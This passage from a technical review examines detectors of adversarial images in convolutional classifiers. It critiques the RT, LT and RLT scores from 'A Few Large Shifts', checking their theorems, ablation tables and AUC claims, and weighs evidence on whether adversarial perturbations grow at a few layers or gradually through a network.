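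Theorem 3 adds the assumption that a mild transformation changes the features and logits of clean images only slightly. It concludes that the logits change more, relative to the features, for the adversarial image than for the clean one. The argument is that a smaller change in the logits could not change the class, which would contradict Theorem 2. But an image near a decision boundary can change class with very little change in its logits. If an adversarial image has logits of 4.01 for "airplane" and 4.00 for "truck", raising the "truck" logit by 0.02 is enough. A clean image with logits of 9 and 1 could have one of them shift by 0.5 and keep its class. If the features of both images changed equally, the clean image's logits would be more sensitive, even though only the adversarial image changed class.

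The linear final layer creates another difficulty for Theorem 3. A given change in $z_L$ changes the logits by the same amount wherever the image lies, so being near a boundary makes the probabilities more sensitive to the last hidden layer but not the logits. With two classes, changing a logit lead from 0 to 0.5 raises the leading class's probability from 50% to 62%, while changing it from 8 to 7.5 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 99.94%. LT uses probabilities, so it can benefit from this effect even though the theorem doesn't establish it.

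By the definition of LT, with one transformation and a negligible $\delta$, an attack raises LT exactly when it increases the product of entropy and deviation by a larger factor than it increases the feature change. Attacks that stop near a decision boundary often meet this condition, but attacks that continue into the wrong class may not.

### Three inputs

In these invented cases, a single transformation produces a feature change of 2 every time, and $\delta$ is negligible.

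| Input | Entropy | Deviation | LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial, near the boundary | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| clean, confident | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −14.5 |
| adversarial, very confident | 0.000001 | 0.001 | −21.4 |

The first image might have probabilities of about 71% for "airplane" and 29% for "truck", and the transformation might change them to 50% each. Its score is then $\log(0.6 \times 0.5 / 2)$, or −1.9, far above the clean image's −14.5.

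The third image is an adversarial example that lies far inside the wrong class. Its deviation is ten times that of the clean image, so its prediction is less stable. But its entropy is 10,000 times smaller, which lowers its LT score to −21.4. A detector that flagged only high LT scores would miss it. Without the entropy weight, this image would score above the clean one instead of below it, at −7.6 compared with −9.9.

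The constant $\delta$ limits how far a score can fall. With $\delta = 0.000001$, the clean image would score −13.8 and the very confident adversarial one −14.5, which would be hard to separate even for a detector that flagged low scores.

### Which terms matter, and is the score squared?

The preprint reports an ablation of LT on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, with results given as AUCs in per cent. It calls one of the terms "logit decidedness", which by elimination must be the prediction deviation.

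| Term removed | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.50 | 98.61 | 97.08 | 99.60 | 97.47 | 98.05 |
| prediction deviation | 99.51 | 94.66 | 82.97 | 96.42 | 95.91 | 93.89 |
| entropy | 97.51 | 59.37 | 89.76 | 57.14 | 97.20 | 80.19 |
| feature change | 94.62 | 65.49 | 99.29 | 50.01 | 97.29 | 81.34 |

Removing entropy makes almost no difference for FGSM and Square Attack, but it leaves LT only slightly better than guessing against PGD and AutoAttack. Removing the feature change does just as much harm against PGD and AutoAttack, but it improves detection of Carlini-Wagner. The deviation is closest to the idea behind LT, yet it adds the least on average. Entropy divided by feature change already has an average AUC of 93.89%, so much of LT's success may come from the confidence of the original prediction rather than its response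 to the transformation.

Entropy's large contribution against PGD is surprising, because PGD usually produces confident wrong answers. In the third case above, the entropy weight pushed the score of such an answer below that of the clean image. The network may have been less confident on the PGD images in this test than in that example. Alternatively, the AUCs may come from a squared score, in which very low values also count as suspicious.

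A preprint figure shows the individual terms of the detection scores under FGSM, and its caption describes the scores as normalized and squared, which suggests squaring. However, the algorithm in the revised paper squares the normalized scores only when it combines LT with RT, and its LT function returns the plain average of the logarithms. The guide to the code lists separate AUCs for RT, LT and the combination but doesn't specify which form of the score was used. None of the 15 AUCs with a term removed is below 50%. This is mild evidence for squaring, because a one-sided score that ranked confident attacks below clean images would give AUCs well under 50%. It remains unclear whether LT is squared when used alone, so anyone using it that way should check both ends of its distribution before setting a threshold.

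### Combining the two tests

RT and LT are on different scales, so adding them directly would let the one with the larger numbers dominate. Their combination, RLT, first replaces each score with its rank among clean images. $\hat{F}_{RT}(s)$ is the share of a reference set of clean images whose RT score is below $s$, with ties counted as half, and $\hat{F}_{LT}$ is the same for LT. This is the empirical distribution of the scores. The normal quantile function $\Phi^{-1}$ then converts each rank into the value that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, for example, and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. RLT adds the squares:

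$$RLT(x) = \Phi^{-1}\left(\hat{F}_{RT}(RT(x))\right)^2 + \Phi^{-1}\left(\hat{F}_{LT}(LT(x))\right)^2.$$

The revised algorithm also keeps the ranks slightly away from 0 and 1, where the quantile function is infinite.

One extreme score is enough to produce a high total:

| RT percentile | LT percentile | Normalized scores | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 1.28 and 1.28 | 3.3 |
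| 98 | 98 | 2.05 and 2.05 | 8.4 |
| 99.9 | 50 | 3.09 and 0 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0 and −3.09 | 9.5 |

If RT and LT were independent on clean images, 5% of clean images would have an RLT above 5.99 and 1% would be above 9.21. At the 1% threshold, the detector would flag the images in the last two rows, each of which is unusual on only one test. At the 5% threshold, it would also flag the image in the third row, although neither of that image's scores would be enough alone.

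The last row shows the effect of squaring on the adversarial image classified with very high confidence. Its raw LT score is low, but if only 0.1% of clean images score lower, its RLT is high. If many clean images are classified with equal confidence, RLT won't separate it from them. Squaring also makes the detector more likely to flag clean images that are unusually easy to classify.

Combining the tests makes the detector less sensitive to attacks that affect only one of them. At an FPR of 5%, a one-sided threshold on RT alone would flag every input above the 95th percentile. With RLT, an input with an ordinary LT score is flagged only if its RT score reaches about the 99.3rd percentile. Ranking also discards information, because all scores beyond the most extreme clean score get the same rank.

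Theorem 4 in the preprint concludes that RLT separates clean from adversarial images, but it assumes most of what it proves. For clean images, RLT averages 2 because each of its two squared normal values averages 1. For adversarial images, the theorem assumes that at least one normalized score is further than $\gamma$ from zero, which makes RLT larger than $\gamma^2$. Clean images can exceed that bound too, and about 13.5% of them would if $\gamma = 2$ and the scores were independent.

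### How RLT compares with other detectors

The preprint compares RLT with several earlier detectors, four of which appear with it below. Deep k-nearest neighbours finds the training images with the most similar activations at each layer and checks whether their labels match the prediction. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses distances to nearby examples to estimate how many dimensions the data have around an activation. LNG builds a graph that connects the input to similar reference images and classifies the graph. BEYOND uses a separate network, trained without labels, to compare an image with up to 50 altered copies of itself.

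LID and LNG are trained on adversarial examples, and the table gives their results on attacks included in their training data. The classifiers are ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. The figures are AUCs in per cent. "CW" stands for Carlini-Wagner and "AA" for AutoAttack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 FGSM | PGD | CW | AA | Square | ImageNet FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
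| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 61.55 | 51.22 | 61.52 | 52.12 | 59.46 | 89.16 | 78.00 | 68.91 |
| LID | 73.61 | 67.98 | 55.68 | 56.33 | 85.94 | 99.24 | 98.09 | 58.83 |
| LNG | 99.88 | 91.39 | 89.74 | 84.03 | 98.82 | 99.53 | 98.42 | 86.05 |
| BEYOND | 98.89 | 99.28 | 99.20 | 99.16 | 99.27 | 97.59 | 96.26 | 95.46 |
| RLT | 99.85 | 99.37 | 99.91 | 99.99 | 95.95 | 97.60 | 99.99 | 91.19 |

RLT beats deep k-nearest neighbours in every column, and it beats LID in every column except FGSM on ImageNet. When LID was trained without the test attacks, its AUC for PGD on ImageNet fell from 98.09% to 52.56%, so RLT has an advantage because it doesn't need adversarial examples.

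BEYOND doesn't need adversarial examples either, and its results are much closer to RLT's. RLT outperforms it most clearly on PGD on ImageNet. RLT does worse on Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where it ranks 4.05% of clean–adversarial pairs wrongly, compared with 0.73% for BEYOND. It also does worse on Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, with an AUC of 91.19% against 95.46%. In that test, RT and LT each score higher alone (92.18% and 94.06%) than combined in RLT.

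RLT's lead on AutoAttack is also doubtful. The revised paper reports how many adversarial images RLT catches at several FPRs, for the same classifier and dataset. With a budget of 8/255, the budget that Yun and colleagues list there for AutoAttack in the standard comparison, RLT catches 88.86% of AutoAttack images at an FPR of 5%, 89.90% at 10%, 91.88% at 25% and 93.87% at 50%. The true-positive rate can't fall as the FPR rises, so these figures put a ceiling on the AUC:

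$$0.05 \times 0.8886 + 0.05 \times 0.8990 + 0.15 \times 0.9188 + 0.25 \times 0.9387 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.962.$$

An AUC of at most 96.2% contradicts the preprint's 99.99% and would put RLT behind BEYOND. The same calculation for Carlini-Wagner gives a maximum of 99.3%, against the preprint's 99.91%. The experiments may have used different attack images or separately trained detectors, but both gaps are far larger than the preprint's reported variation between runs, which is about 0.01 points or less for these two attacks.

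The preprint's conclusion calls RLT state of the art and significantly better than existing detectors. The revised abstract claims only strong detection with substantially less computation than detectors that use external networks or search a reference set. The comparison with BEYOND fits the abstract's claim better.

The preprint also tests RLT on CIFAR-100 with four other convolutional networks, but doesn't compare it with other detectors there. RLT's average AUC over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack was between 97.31% and 98.95%. On three of the four networks, one test alone did slightly better than the combination (LT on ResNet-18, RT on MobileNet and ShuffleNet). A defender without adversarial examples wouldn't know which test to choose, so combining them protects against picking the wrong one, with a small loss of accuracy.

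### Computing cost

RLT's main saving is in size. These are the preprint's figures for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Operations (billions) | Parameters (millions) | Added size relative to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 | 1.49 |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 | 4.81 |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 11.91 |

RLT has about an eighth as many parameters as BEYOND, but one and a half times as many as the classifier it protects. In the revised paper, shrinking the detector for ResNet-110 from 5.16 million parameters to about 74,000, or 4% of the classifier's size, lowered the AUC only from 99.84% to 99.63%. For ShuffleNet, shrinking the detector from 2.79 million parameters to about 190,000 lowered it by 1.5 points.

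The number of operations listed for RLT seems low. ResNet-110 has 108 convolutions within its blocks, each with roughly 2.4 million multiplications, so one pass takes about 0.25 billion. LT needs an extra pass for every transformation. Four transformations would take about a billion multiplications, twice the total listed for all of RLT, so the listed figure probably covers fewer transformations or omits some of the passes.

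Fewer transformations would probably be enough. In the preprint's test, LT's average AUC was only 0.01 points lower with one transformation than with four. A single transformation would still roughly double the classifier's computation, whereas RT and Layer Regression reuse activations the classifier has already computed.

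## Do adversarial perturbations concentrate in a few layers?

An adversarial change could grow a little at every layer, or in one or two large jumps. RT's concentration term gives extra weight to errors concentrated in a few layers, which helps only if attacks tend to produce that pattern. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared two layers of ResNet-50, the first and the last hidden one, so their check shows that the change grows between them but not at which layers.

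### One assumption, two versions

Yun and colleagues assume that the growth comes in jumps. Write $d_k$ for the average squared change per number at layer $k$, which outputs $D_k$ numbers:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{D_k}\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

Under the 2025 preprint's A Few Large Shifts assumption, $d_{k+1} \gg d_k$ at a small set of layers and $d_{k+1} \approx d_k$ at the rest. The preprint's explanation is that an attack pushes the activations into fragile regions in a few layers.

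This version is hard to test because it puts no number on "much larger" or on "small". The revised paper replaces it with quantities that can be measured:

- The amplification ratio $A_k$ is $d_{k+1}/d_k$, apart from a small constant (0.0001) that keeps it finite when $d_k$ is close to zero.
- The clean reference bound $b_k$ is the average of $A_k$ over harmless alterations of clean images, plus three standard deviations.
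- The concentration $C_s$ is the sum of the $s$ largest ratios divided by the sum of all of them.

A shift counts as large if $A_k$ exceeds $b_k$, and the shifts are few if $C_s$ is high for a small $s$. Suppose $d_k$ goes from 0.001 to 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and then 0.16. The ratios are 2, 2, 2 and 20, so $C_1$, the largest ratio's share of the sum, is 20/26, or 77%.

The revised paper also links the ratio to the layer's local Lipschitz constant $\Lambda_k$, the largest factor by which the layer stretches distances near the input in question. Squared distances can grow by at most $\Lambda_k^2$, so

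$$A_k \leq \frac{D_k}{D_{k+1}}\Lambda_k^2.$$

If two layers have the same number of values, a ratio of 100 means that the step between them stretches some nearby change at least tenfold. A low ratio doesn't show that the step is stable, because the attack may not have used the direction that the step stretches most.

### The case for gradual growth

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) states the rival view, that an attack's effect on the features "gradually increases" with depth. The best argument for this view is that small increases compound. ResNet-110 has 54 residual blocks. If each block made the change 5% larger, the final change would be about 14 times the original. $d_k$, which grows with the square of the change, would rise 194-fold overall but only by a factor of 1.10 from one block to the next.

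*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a result for convolutional networks with random weights. An input $x$ with $d$ values typically has an adversarial example at an L2 distance of order $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which is essentially the nearest possible, and one gradient step can find it. For a CIFAR image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so the distance is around 2% of the image's L2 norm, times an unknown constant. Adversarial examples can therefore exist even when training hasn't made any layer fragile. But the theorem doesn't track how the perturbation changes from layer to layer, and training may still make it jump at some layers.

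Measurements on trained networks depend heavily on the metric. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports a sensitivity ratio that rises layer by layer under attack. In the later layers of one network, it rose at every ReLU and fell at every convolution. A ReLU can't increase the difference between two values. For example, 0.5 and −0.3 differ by 0.8 before the ReLU and by 0.5 after it. The ratio therefore probably rises at the ReLUs because its denominator shrinks.

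Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, followed 1,000 images from TinyImageNet, a 200-class miniature of ImageNet, through five convolutional networks. Their results suggested gradual growth or a sudden jump, depending on how they measured the distance between clean and altered activations. The cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the activations, rose gradually through the convolutional layers of three networks and went up, down and up again in the other two. The Euclidean distance, divided by the number of values in the layer, stayed small through all the convolutional layers and jumped at the final, fully connected layer.

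The leap may partly result from dividing the distance by the number of values in the layer. If every value changes by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.1 times the square root of the number of values. Dividing by the number of values then gives 0.0007 for a layer with 20,000 values and 0.007 for one with 200, a tenfold difference even though each value changed by the same amount. Yun and colleagues avoid this problem by squaring the distance before they divide. Yoon and colleagues also computed their attacks on a different network, and many of the images did not cause errors. Their ResNet-50 still labelled 98.9% of one FGSM set correctly.

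### What the ratios look like

In the revised paper, Yun and colleagues measured the ratios for 12 combinations of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) and three datasets. They attacked each combination with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. The harmless alterations were random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They recorded activations only at the ends of the main stages, so each image has eight ratios in a ResNet and seven in a VGG.

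On average, at least one ratio exceeded its bound for 87.51% of attacked inputs and 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones. For attacked inputs, the largest ratio made up 70.17% of the sum of all the ratios. If the ratios were equal, that share would be 12.5% for a ResNet and 14.3% for a VGG.

| Dataset | Network | Harmless inputs over a bound (%) | Attacked inputs over a bound (%) | Share of the largest ratio (%) | Most common place of the largest ratio |
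|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3.64 | 97.50 | 89.91 | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 3.27 | 89.78 | 75.84 | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 4.13 | 95.82 | 67.01 | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 4.35 | 96.79 | 62.71 | last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 2.36 | 83.46 | 59.80 | last residual stage |
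| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 3.14 | 84.14 | 50.83 | last residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 2.86 | 82.26 | 79.61 | last convolutional block |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 2.74 | 83.94 | 77.57 | last convolutional block |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 4.19 | 84.56 | 75.69 | last residual stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 4.58 | 86.22 | 71.36 | last residual stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 3.74 | 84.09 | 53.23 | input to first block |
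| ImageNet | VGG-13 | 3.86 | 81.58 | 78.44 | input to first block |

Attacked inputs exceed a bound far more often than harmless ones in all 12 rows. The lowest rate for any single attack was 58.41%, on VGG-11 with CIFAR-100, and the highest rate for any single harmless alteration was 9.00%. The location of the peak is much less consistent. In VGG-11, it occurs at the logits, the last convolutional block or the first block, depending on the dataset. A detector that monitors only one layer would therefore not transfer well.

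The 87.51% figure supports the assumption that the shifts are large, but not that they are few, because an input counts towards it whether one of its ratios exceeds a bound or all eight do. The concentration is the evidence that they are few.

About 12.5% of attacked inputs stay within every RT bound. This includes 5.23% of all attacked inputs that exceed the LT bound, nearly all of them from Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, and 7.26% that exceed neither kind of bound. LT probably flags the first group because they lie close to a decision boundary. The preprint says that attacks RT misses and LT catches have their large shift at the logits, but RT's ratios include the step from the last hidden layer to the logits, so an input within every RT bound shows no unusual growth there either.

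The measurement also leaves out ResNet-110, the network used for most of the paper's CIFAR-10 detection results, and includes Square Attack only as part of AutoAttack.

### Harmless changes of the same size

A flip changes an image far more than an attack does. If the colour values of an image and its mirror image typically differ by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared change is 0.0625. For an attack with a budget of 8/255, it is at most 0.00098, about 64 times less. If both changes were equally large at the logits, the attack would have grown about 64 times as much because it started smaller. Developers also usually train image classifiers on cropped and flipped copies, which teaches the network to suppress the changes that cropping and flipping cause.

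Yun and colleagues don't say whether they matched the harmless changes to the attacks in size, or how strong the noise was. A related experiment in the revised paper suggests that the kind of harmless change matters. They combined the largest ratio with LT in a single score and set the threshold for a 5% FPR on one kind of change at a time. The score caught 97.76% of attacked inputs when the threshold was set on flips and 96.12% when it was set on crops, but only 79.83% when it was set on noise. The noise threshold also flagged 65.60% of crops and 54.25% of flips, so noise and the geometric changes affect the score differently. Because the score includes LT, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the ratios.

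In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) used FGSM to fool a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, then compared the FGSM perturbations with random noise scaled to the same size. The network has three stages of 18 residual blocks each. In the first two stages, both perturbations mostly grew, but FGSM's grew faster. In the third stage, the noise shrank, while the FGSM perturbation grew sharply towards the end.

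Both views are therefore partly right about this network. The change grew gradually through most of the layers, then jumped only when the perturbation was adversarial. The jump's position also agrees with the revised paper's results for ResNets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the largest ratio most often falls at the last residual stage. However, the evidence is limited, because Rothauge and colleagues plot only ten images and one attack, and their plots stop before the logits.

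### Fragile places or fragile directions?

Rothauge and colleagues also looked for the cause of the jump. For small changes, a residual block acts roughly like a matrix. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular directions that it stretches or shrinks by fixed factors, called singular values. If a block has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5, a change along the first direction triples in length, while a random change typically grows by a factor of about 1.85.

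Most of the singular values in ResNet-110 were 1, because the skip connection passes a block's input straight through to its output. Towards the end of the third stage, fewer directions had singular values above 1, which should have made it harder for a perturbation to grow. The FGSM perturbation still grew because, unlike random noise, it had lined up with the direction that the last block stretches most.

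This is also why we can't tell from a layer's weights alone where an attack will grow. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) concludes that a perturbation grows at layers whose weights have a largest singular value above 1 and shrinks where that value is below 1. Only the claim about shrinking follows, because the largest singular value is an upper limit on growth. In the example above, the largest singular value is 3, but a perturbation along the third direction still shrinks by half.

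The alignment result fits poorly with the preprint's fragile-region account. If an attack worked by pushing activations into a region where the layer is unusually sensitive, the singular values should vary from image to image. Rothauge and colleagues found that they hardly varied, although they compared clean images only with each other, not with attacked ones. The fragile-region account can't be right at the logits, because the final layer is linear and so equally sensitive everywhere. If attacks have higher ratios than harmless changes there, as they may on CIFAR-10, the direction of the change must be the reason.

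### How the measure can create a peak

Three features of the concentration can make growth look more localised than it is. One is that it adds ratios, although growth multiplies. Ratios of 2, 2, 2 and 20 produce a total growth of 160. The last ratio makes up 77% of the sum but only 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. The gap can be larger when there are more layers. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has the highest concentration in the table, 89.91%. Seven ratios of 2 and one of 125 would give about the same figure, yet the seven smaller ratios together would contribute half of the logarithmic growth.

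If some layers shrink the change, the sum can also hide how much the peak matters. With ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 20, the change grows only 2.5 times overall, even though the last layer multiplies it by 20. Reporting the logarithm of every ratio would show both cases.

The scale of each layer's outputs also matters, as it did for Mumcu and Yilmaz's conjecture. Multiplying a layer's outputs by ten, and dividing the next layer's weights by ten to compensate, raises the ratio for the step into the layer 100-fold and lowers the ratio for the step out of it 100-fold. Doing this to the first layer of the example changes the ratios from 2, 2, 2 and 20 to 200, 0.02, 2 and 20. The peak moves from the last step to the first, and its share of the total rises from 77% to 90%.

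Comparing pixels with activations is especially arbitrary because they have no common unit. The peaks between the input and the first block of the ImageNet VGGs may therefore reflect only the scale of the first block's outputs.

The number of values in each layer has a similar effect. Suppose an attack lowers one logit by 5, raises another by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The total squared change is 50, so the average per logit is 5 with 10 classes, 0.5 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. The attack's ratio at the logits is therefore 100 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. This could explain why the peak falls at the logits for all four CIFAR-10 networks and for none of the others. The Lipschitz bound also suggests this explanation. ResNet-18 normally has 512 values in its last hidden layer, so a ratio of 100 at the 10 logits requires a stretch of only 1.4.

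Two other possible artefacts look less serious:

- **Stages of unequal length.** A stage with six layers that each multiply $d_k$ by 1.5 has a ratio of 11.4, while a single such layer has a ratio of 1.5. But steady growth would put ResNet-34's peak at its third stage, which has six residual blocks, and not at its last stage, which has three.
- **Pooling.** Average pooling can't raise $d_k$, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. With separate 2-by-2 windows it can raise $d_k$ at most fourfold, which happens when only the largest value in each window changes.

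Comparing each ratio with its own bound cancels the effects of units and layer size, since harmless changes pass through the same layers. These effects therefore don't explain the difference between 87.51% and 3.57%, though the size of the harmless changes still might. They could also explain the 70.17%, and Yun and colleagues don't report the corresponding share for harmless changes. If crops, flips and noise also had about 70% of their sum in one ratio, the concentration would be a property of the networks rather than the attacks. Dividing each ratio by its typical value for harmless noise of equal size, before computing the concentration, would resolve most of these problems.

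### Jumps are not the same as reconstruction errors

In the preprint, Yun and colleagues supported the assumption by applying the softmax to RT's reconstruction errors on ResNet-110 and plotting the result layer by layer. Clean images had a fairly flat profile, while some attacks had sharp peaks. They interpreted these peaks as jumps in the activations. In the revised paper, they treat the direct comparison of clean and altered activations as the real test.

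An amplification ratio requires the clean original, which a detector never has, whereas RT's errors come from the suspect image alone. The two measures can give opposite answers. Add a layer to the earlier toy classifier, so that clean trucks produce 1 at all three layers and clean airplanes produce 5. An attack on a truck changes the three numbers to 1.1, 1.2 and 5:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Last hidden layer |
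|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked truck | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Squared change from the clean truck | 0.01 | 0.04 | 16 |
| RT's reconstruction | 5 | 5 | – |
| RT's squared error | 15.2 | 14.4 | – |

The amplification ratios are 4 and 400, so the growth is extremely concentrated. RT's errors are large but almost equal, because a single jump at the end makes every earlier layer differ from the reconstruction.

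Conversely, the softmax can turn a gradual rise in error into a sharp peak. If three layers have reconstruction errors of 2, 4 and 8, each error is twice the one before, but the softmax gives the last layer 98% of the total. A sharp peak in the preprint's plot could therefore come from errors that rise steadily with depth, or from one layer whose errors are naturally large.

High detection rates are weak evidence that attacks concentrate in a few layers, because RT can also work when they don't. In the truck example, the mean error alone would be enough to detect the attack. In the ablation on ResNet-110, removing the concentration term lowered RT's AUC by only about one point on average.

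## Why do different attacks disturb different layers, and how stable is the pattern?

An attack's layer signature is the pattern of disturbance it produces across the layers of a given network. If signatures were the same in every network, FGSM would always disturb the same part, and a defender could tell from the disturbed layers which attack had produced an image. Several studies report differences between attacks that look like signatures, but they disagree about which attacks produce similar patterns.

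### Early layers for FGSM, late layers for the rest

Wójcik and colleagues measured how much each of their autoencoders helped to detect each attack. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the reconstruction error and latent norm from every autoencoder. A random forest also shows how much each feature contributes to its decisions, so they could add up the contributions for each block of layers. An early block contributed most for FGSM, while the last blocks contributed most for BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They report this pattern for a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet on three datasets, so it doesn't rest on a single network. (Their main text and appendix disagree about whether the best block for FGSM is the first or the second.)

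They attribute this to FGSM quickly pushing the activations off the manifold of clean data, while more sophisticated attacks keep them on it for several layers. But the contributions compare blocks only within each attack, so they don't show that FGSM disturbs the early layers more than PGD does. Suppose an early block detects both attacks with an AUC of 97%, and a late block detects FGSM with 90% and PGD with 99.9%. The forest would rely on the early block for FGSM and the late block for PGD, even though the early block detects both equally well.

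*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack can exploit the overlap by activating many features slightly. Gorton and Lewis counted active features, a measure that allows a direct comparison, by training sparse autoencoders on an ImageNet ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder has a wide hidden layer instead of a bottleneck, but only a few of its units are active for any input, and each unit ideally stands for one feature. The table gives the average number of active features over 100,000 images.

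| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM relative to clean | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

FGSM's effect on the count fades with depth and PGD's grows, which agrees with Wójcik and colleagues. The two attacks are level at stage 1, so PGD stands out because of what happens later and not because it leaves the early layers alone. (The network may not be a ResNet-18. The layer widths that Gorton and Lewis list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.)

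A large disturbance can leave the number of active features unchanged. If FGSM replaced 60 truck features at stage 4 with 60 airplane features, the count would stay at 126. Gorton and Lewis also don't report the perturbation budgets or the number of PGD steps, so PGD may simply have been the stronger attack.

FGSM does leave a trace at the end of the network, according to *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025). Its detector runs each image through a normal classifier and a second one retrained on compressed images, then measures how far the two disagree in the last layer before the softmax. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 100% of FGSM and PGD images, 98.0% of Square Attack images and 97.8% of Carlini-Wagner images. All four rates were also above 97% on CIFAR-100 and on a 50-class set of ImageNet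 images. The detector relies partly on the second network, so these rates don't measure the disturbance in one layer alone. They still make it unlikely that FGSM's effect has vanished by the end of the network, despite what the ratio of 1.02 might suggest.

### Hidden layers or logits?

In the 2025 preprint of *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun and colleagues divide the attacks differently. In their plots of RT's errors across the layers of ResNet-110, FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack produced sharp peaks at certain hidden layers, while PGD and Square Attack produced smoother curves like those of clean images. They concluded that PGD and Square Attack act mainly at the logits.

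This grouping puts Carlini-Wagner with FGSM and separates it from PGD, whereas Wójcik and colleagues found the opposite. Yun and colleagues support their grouping with the AUCs of their two tests. On ResNet-110, RT has a higher AUC than LT on the first group and a lower one on the second. The preprint also has results for five other networks. Each cell of the table gives RT's AUC and then LT's, in per cent, with the higher in bold.

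| Network and data | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | **99.93** / 97.50 | 96.89 / **98.61** | **99.99** / 97.08 | **99.99** / 99.60 | 85.38 / **97.47** |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 94.31 / **96.18** | **99.99** / 97.89 | 92.18 / **94.06** | – | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 87.83 / **97.83** | **99.21** / 97.53 | – | **99.98** / 99.47 | – |
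| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | **99.02** / 94.73 | **99.31** / 87.50 | – | **99.99** / 91.74 | – |
| ShuffleNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | **98.38** / 94.82 | **97.35** / 90.34 | – | **99.97** / 96.81 | – |
| RepVGG, CIFAR-100 | **91.77** / 90.38 | **98.94** / 96.57 | – | **99.99** / 99.26 | – |

On DenseNet-121, the order reverses for all three attacks. The gaps are only about two points, but that is at least four times the largest variation between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Under PGD, LT scores higher than RT only on ResNet-110, and RT scores higher on the other five networks. Under FGSM, LT scores ten points higher on ResNet-18, while RT scores more than four points higher on MobileNet, although the dataset and budget are the same. If these scores show where an attack acts, that location depends on the network.

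The preprint's descriptions of PGD change with the results. In the discussion of CIFAR-10, PGD causes "minimal internal distortion", but in the discussion of ImageNet it is an example of "strong perturbations" that suit RT, even though its budget is 0.02 in both tests.

The scores are also unreliable for identifying which layers an attack disturbs, because a single jump at a late layer can raise all of RT's errors, and LT depends on the hidden layers as well as the logits.

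In one of the preprint's ablations, Yun and colleagues examined how much the RT score depends on the detector itself. They varied the size of the recovery modules and measured the change in RT's AUC, in percentage points, relative to modules five layers deep and 512 units wide.

| Change to the modules | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers instead of 5 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +4.25 |
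| 2 layers instead of 5 | +0.55 | −2.03 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +10.96 |
| 128 units instead of 512 | −0.54 | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.00 | +4.13 |
| 64 units instead of 512 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.00 | +8.34 |

Adding the 10.96-point gain from smaller recovery modules to RT's main result for Square Attack would give 96.34%, close to LT's 97.47%. Since changing the modules doesn't change what an attack does to the classifier, Square Attack must disturb the relationship between hidden layers quite strongly, and larger modules fail to detect it. However, smaller modules lower the score for PGD, which the preprint groups with Square Attack. Yun and colleagues credit the gains to smaller modules being flatter, meaning that their output changes less when the last hidden layer changes, but this doesn't explain why PGD becomes harder to detect.

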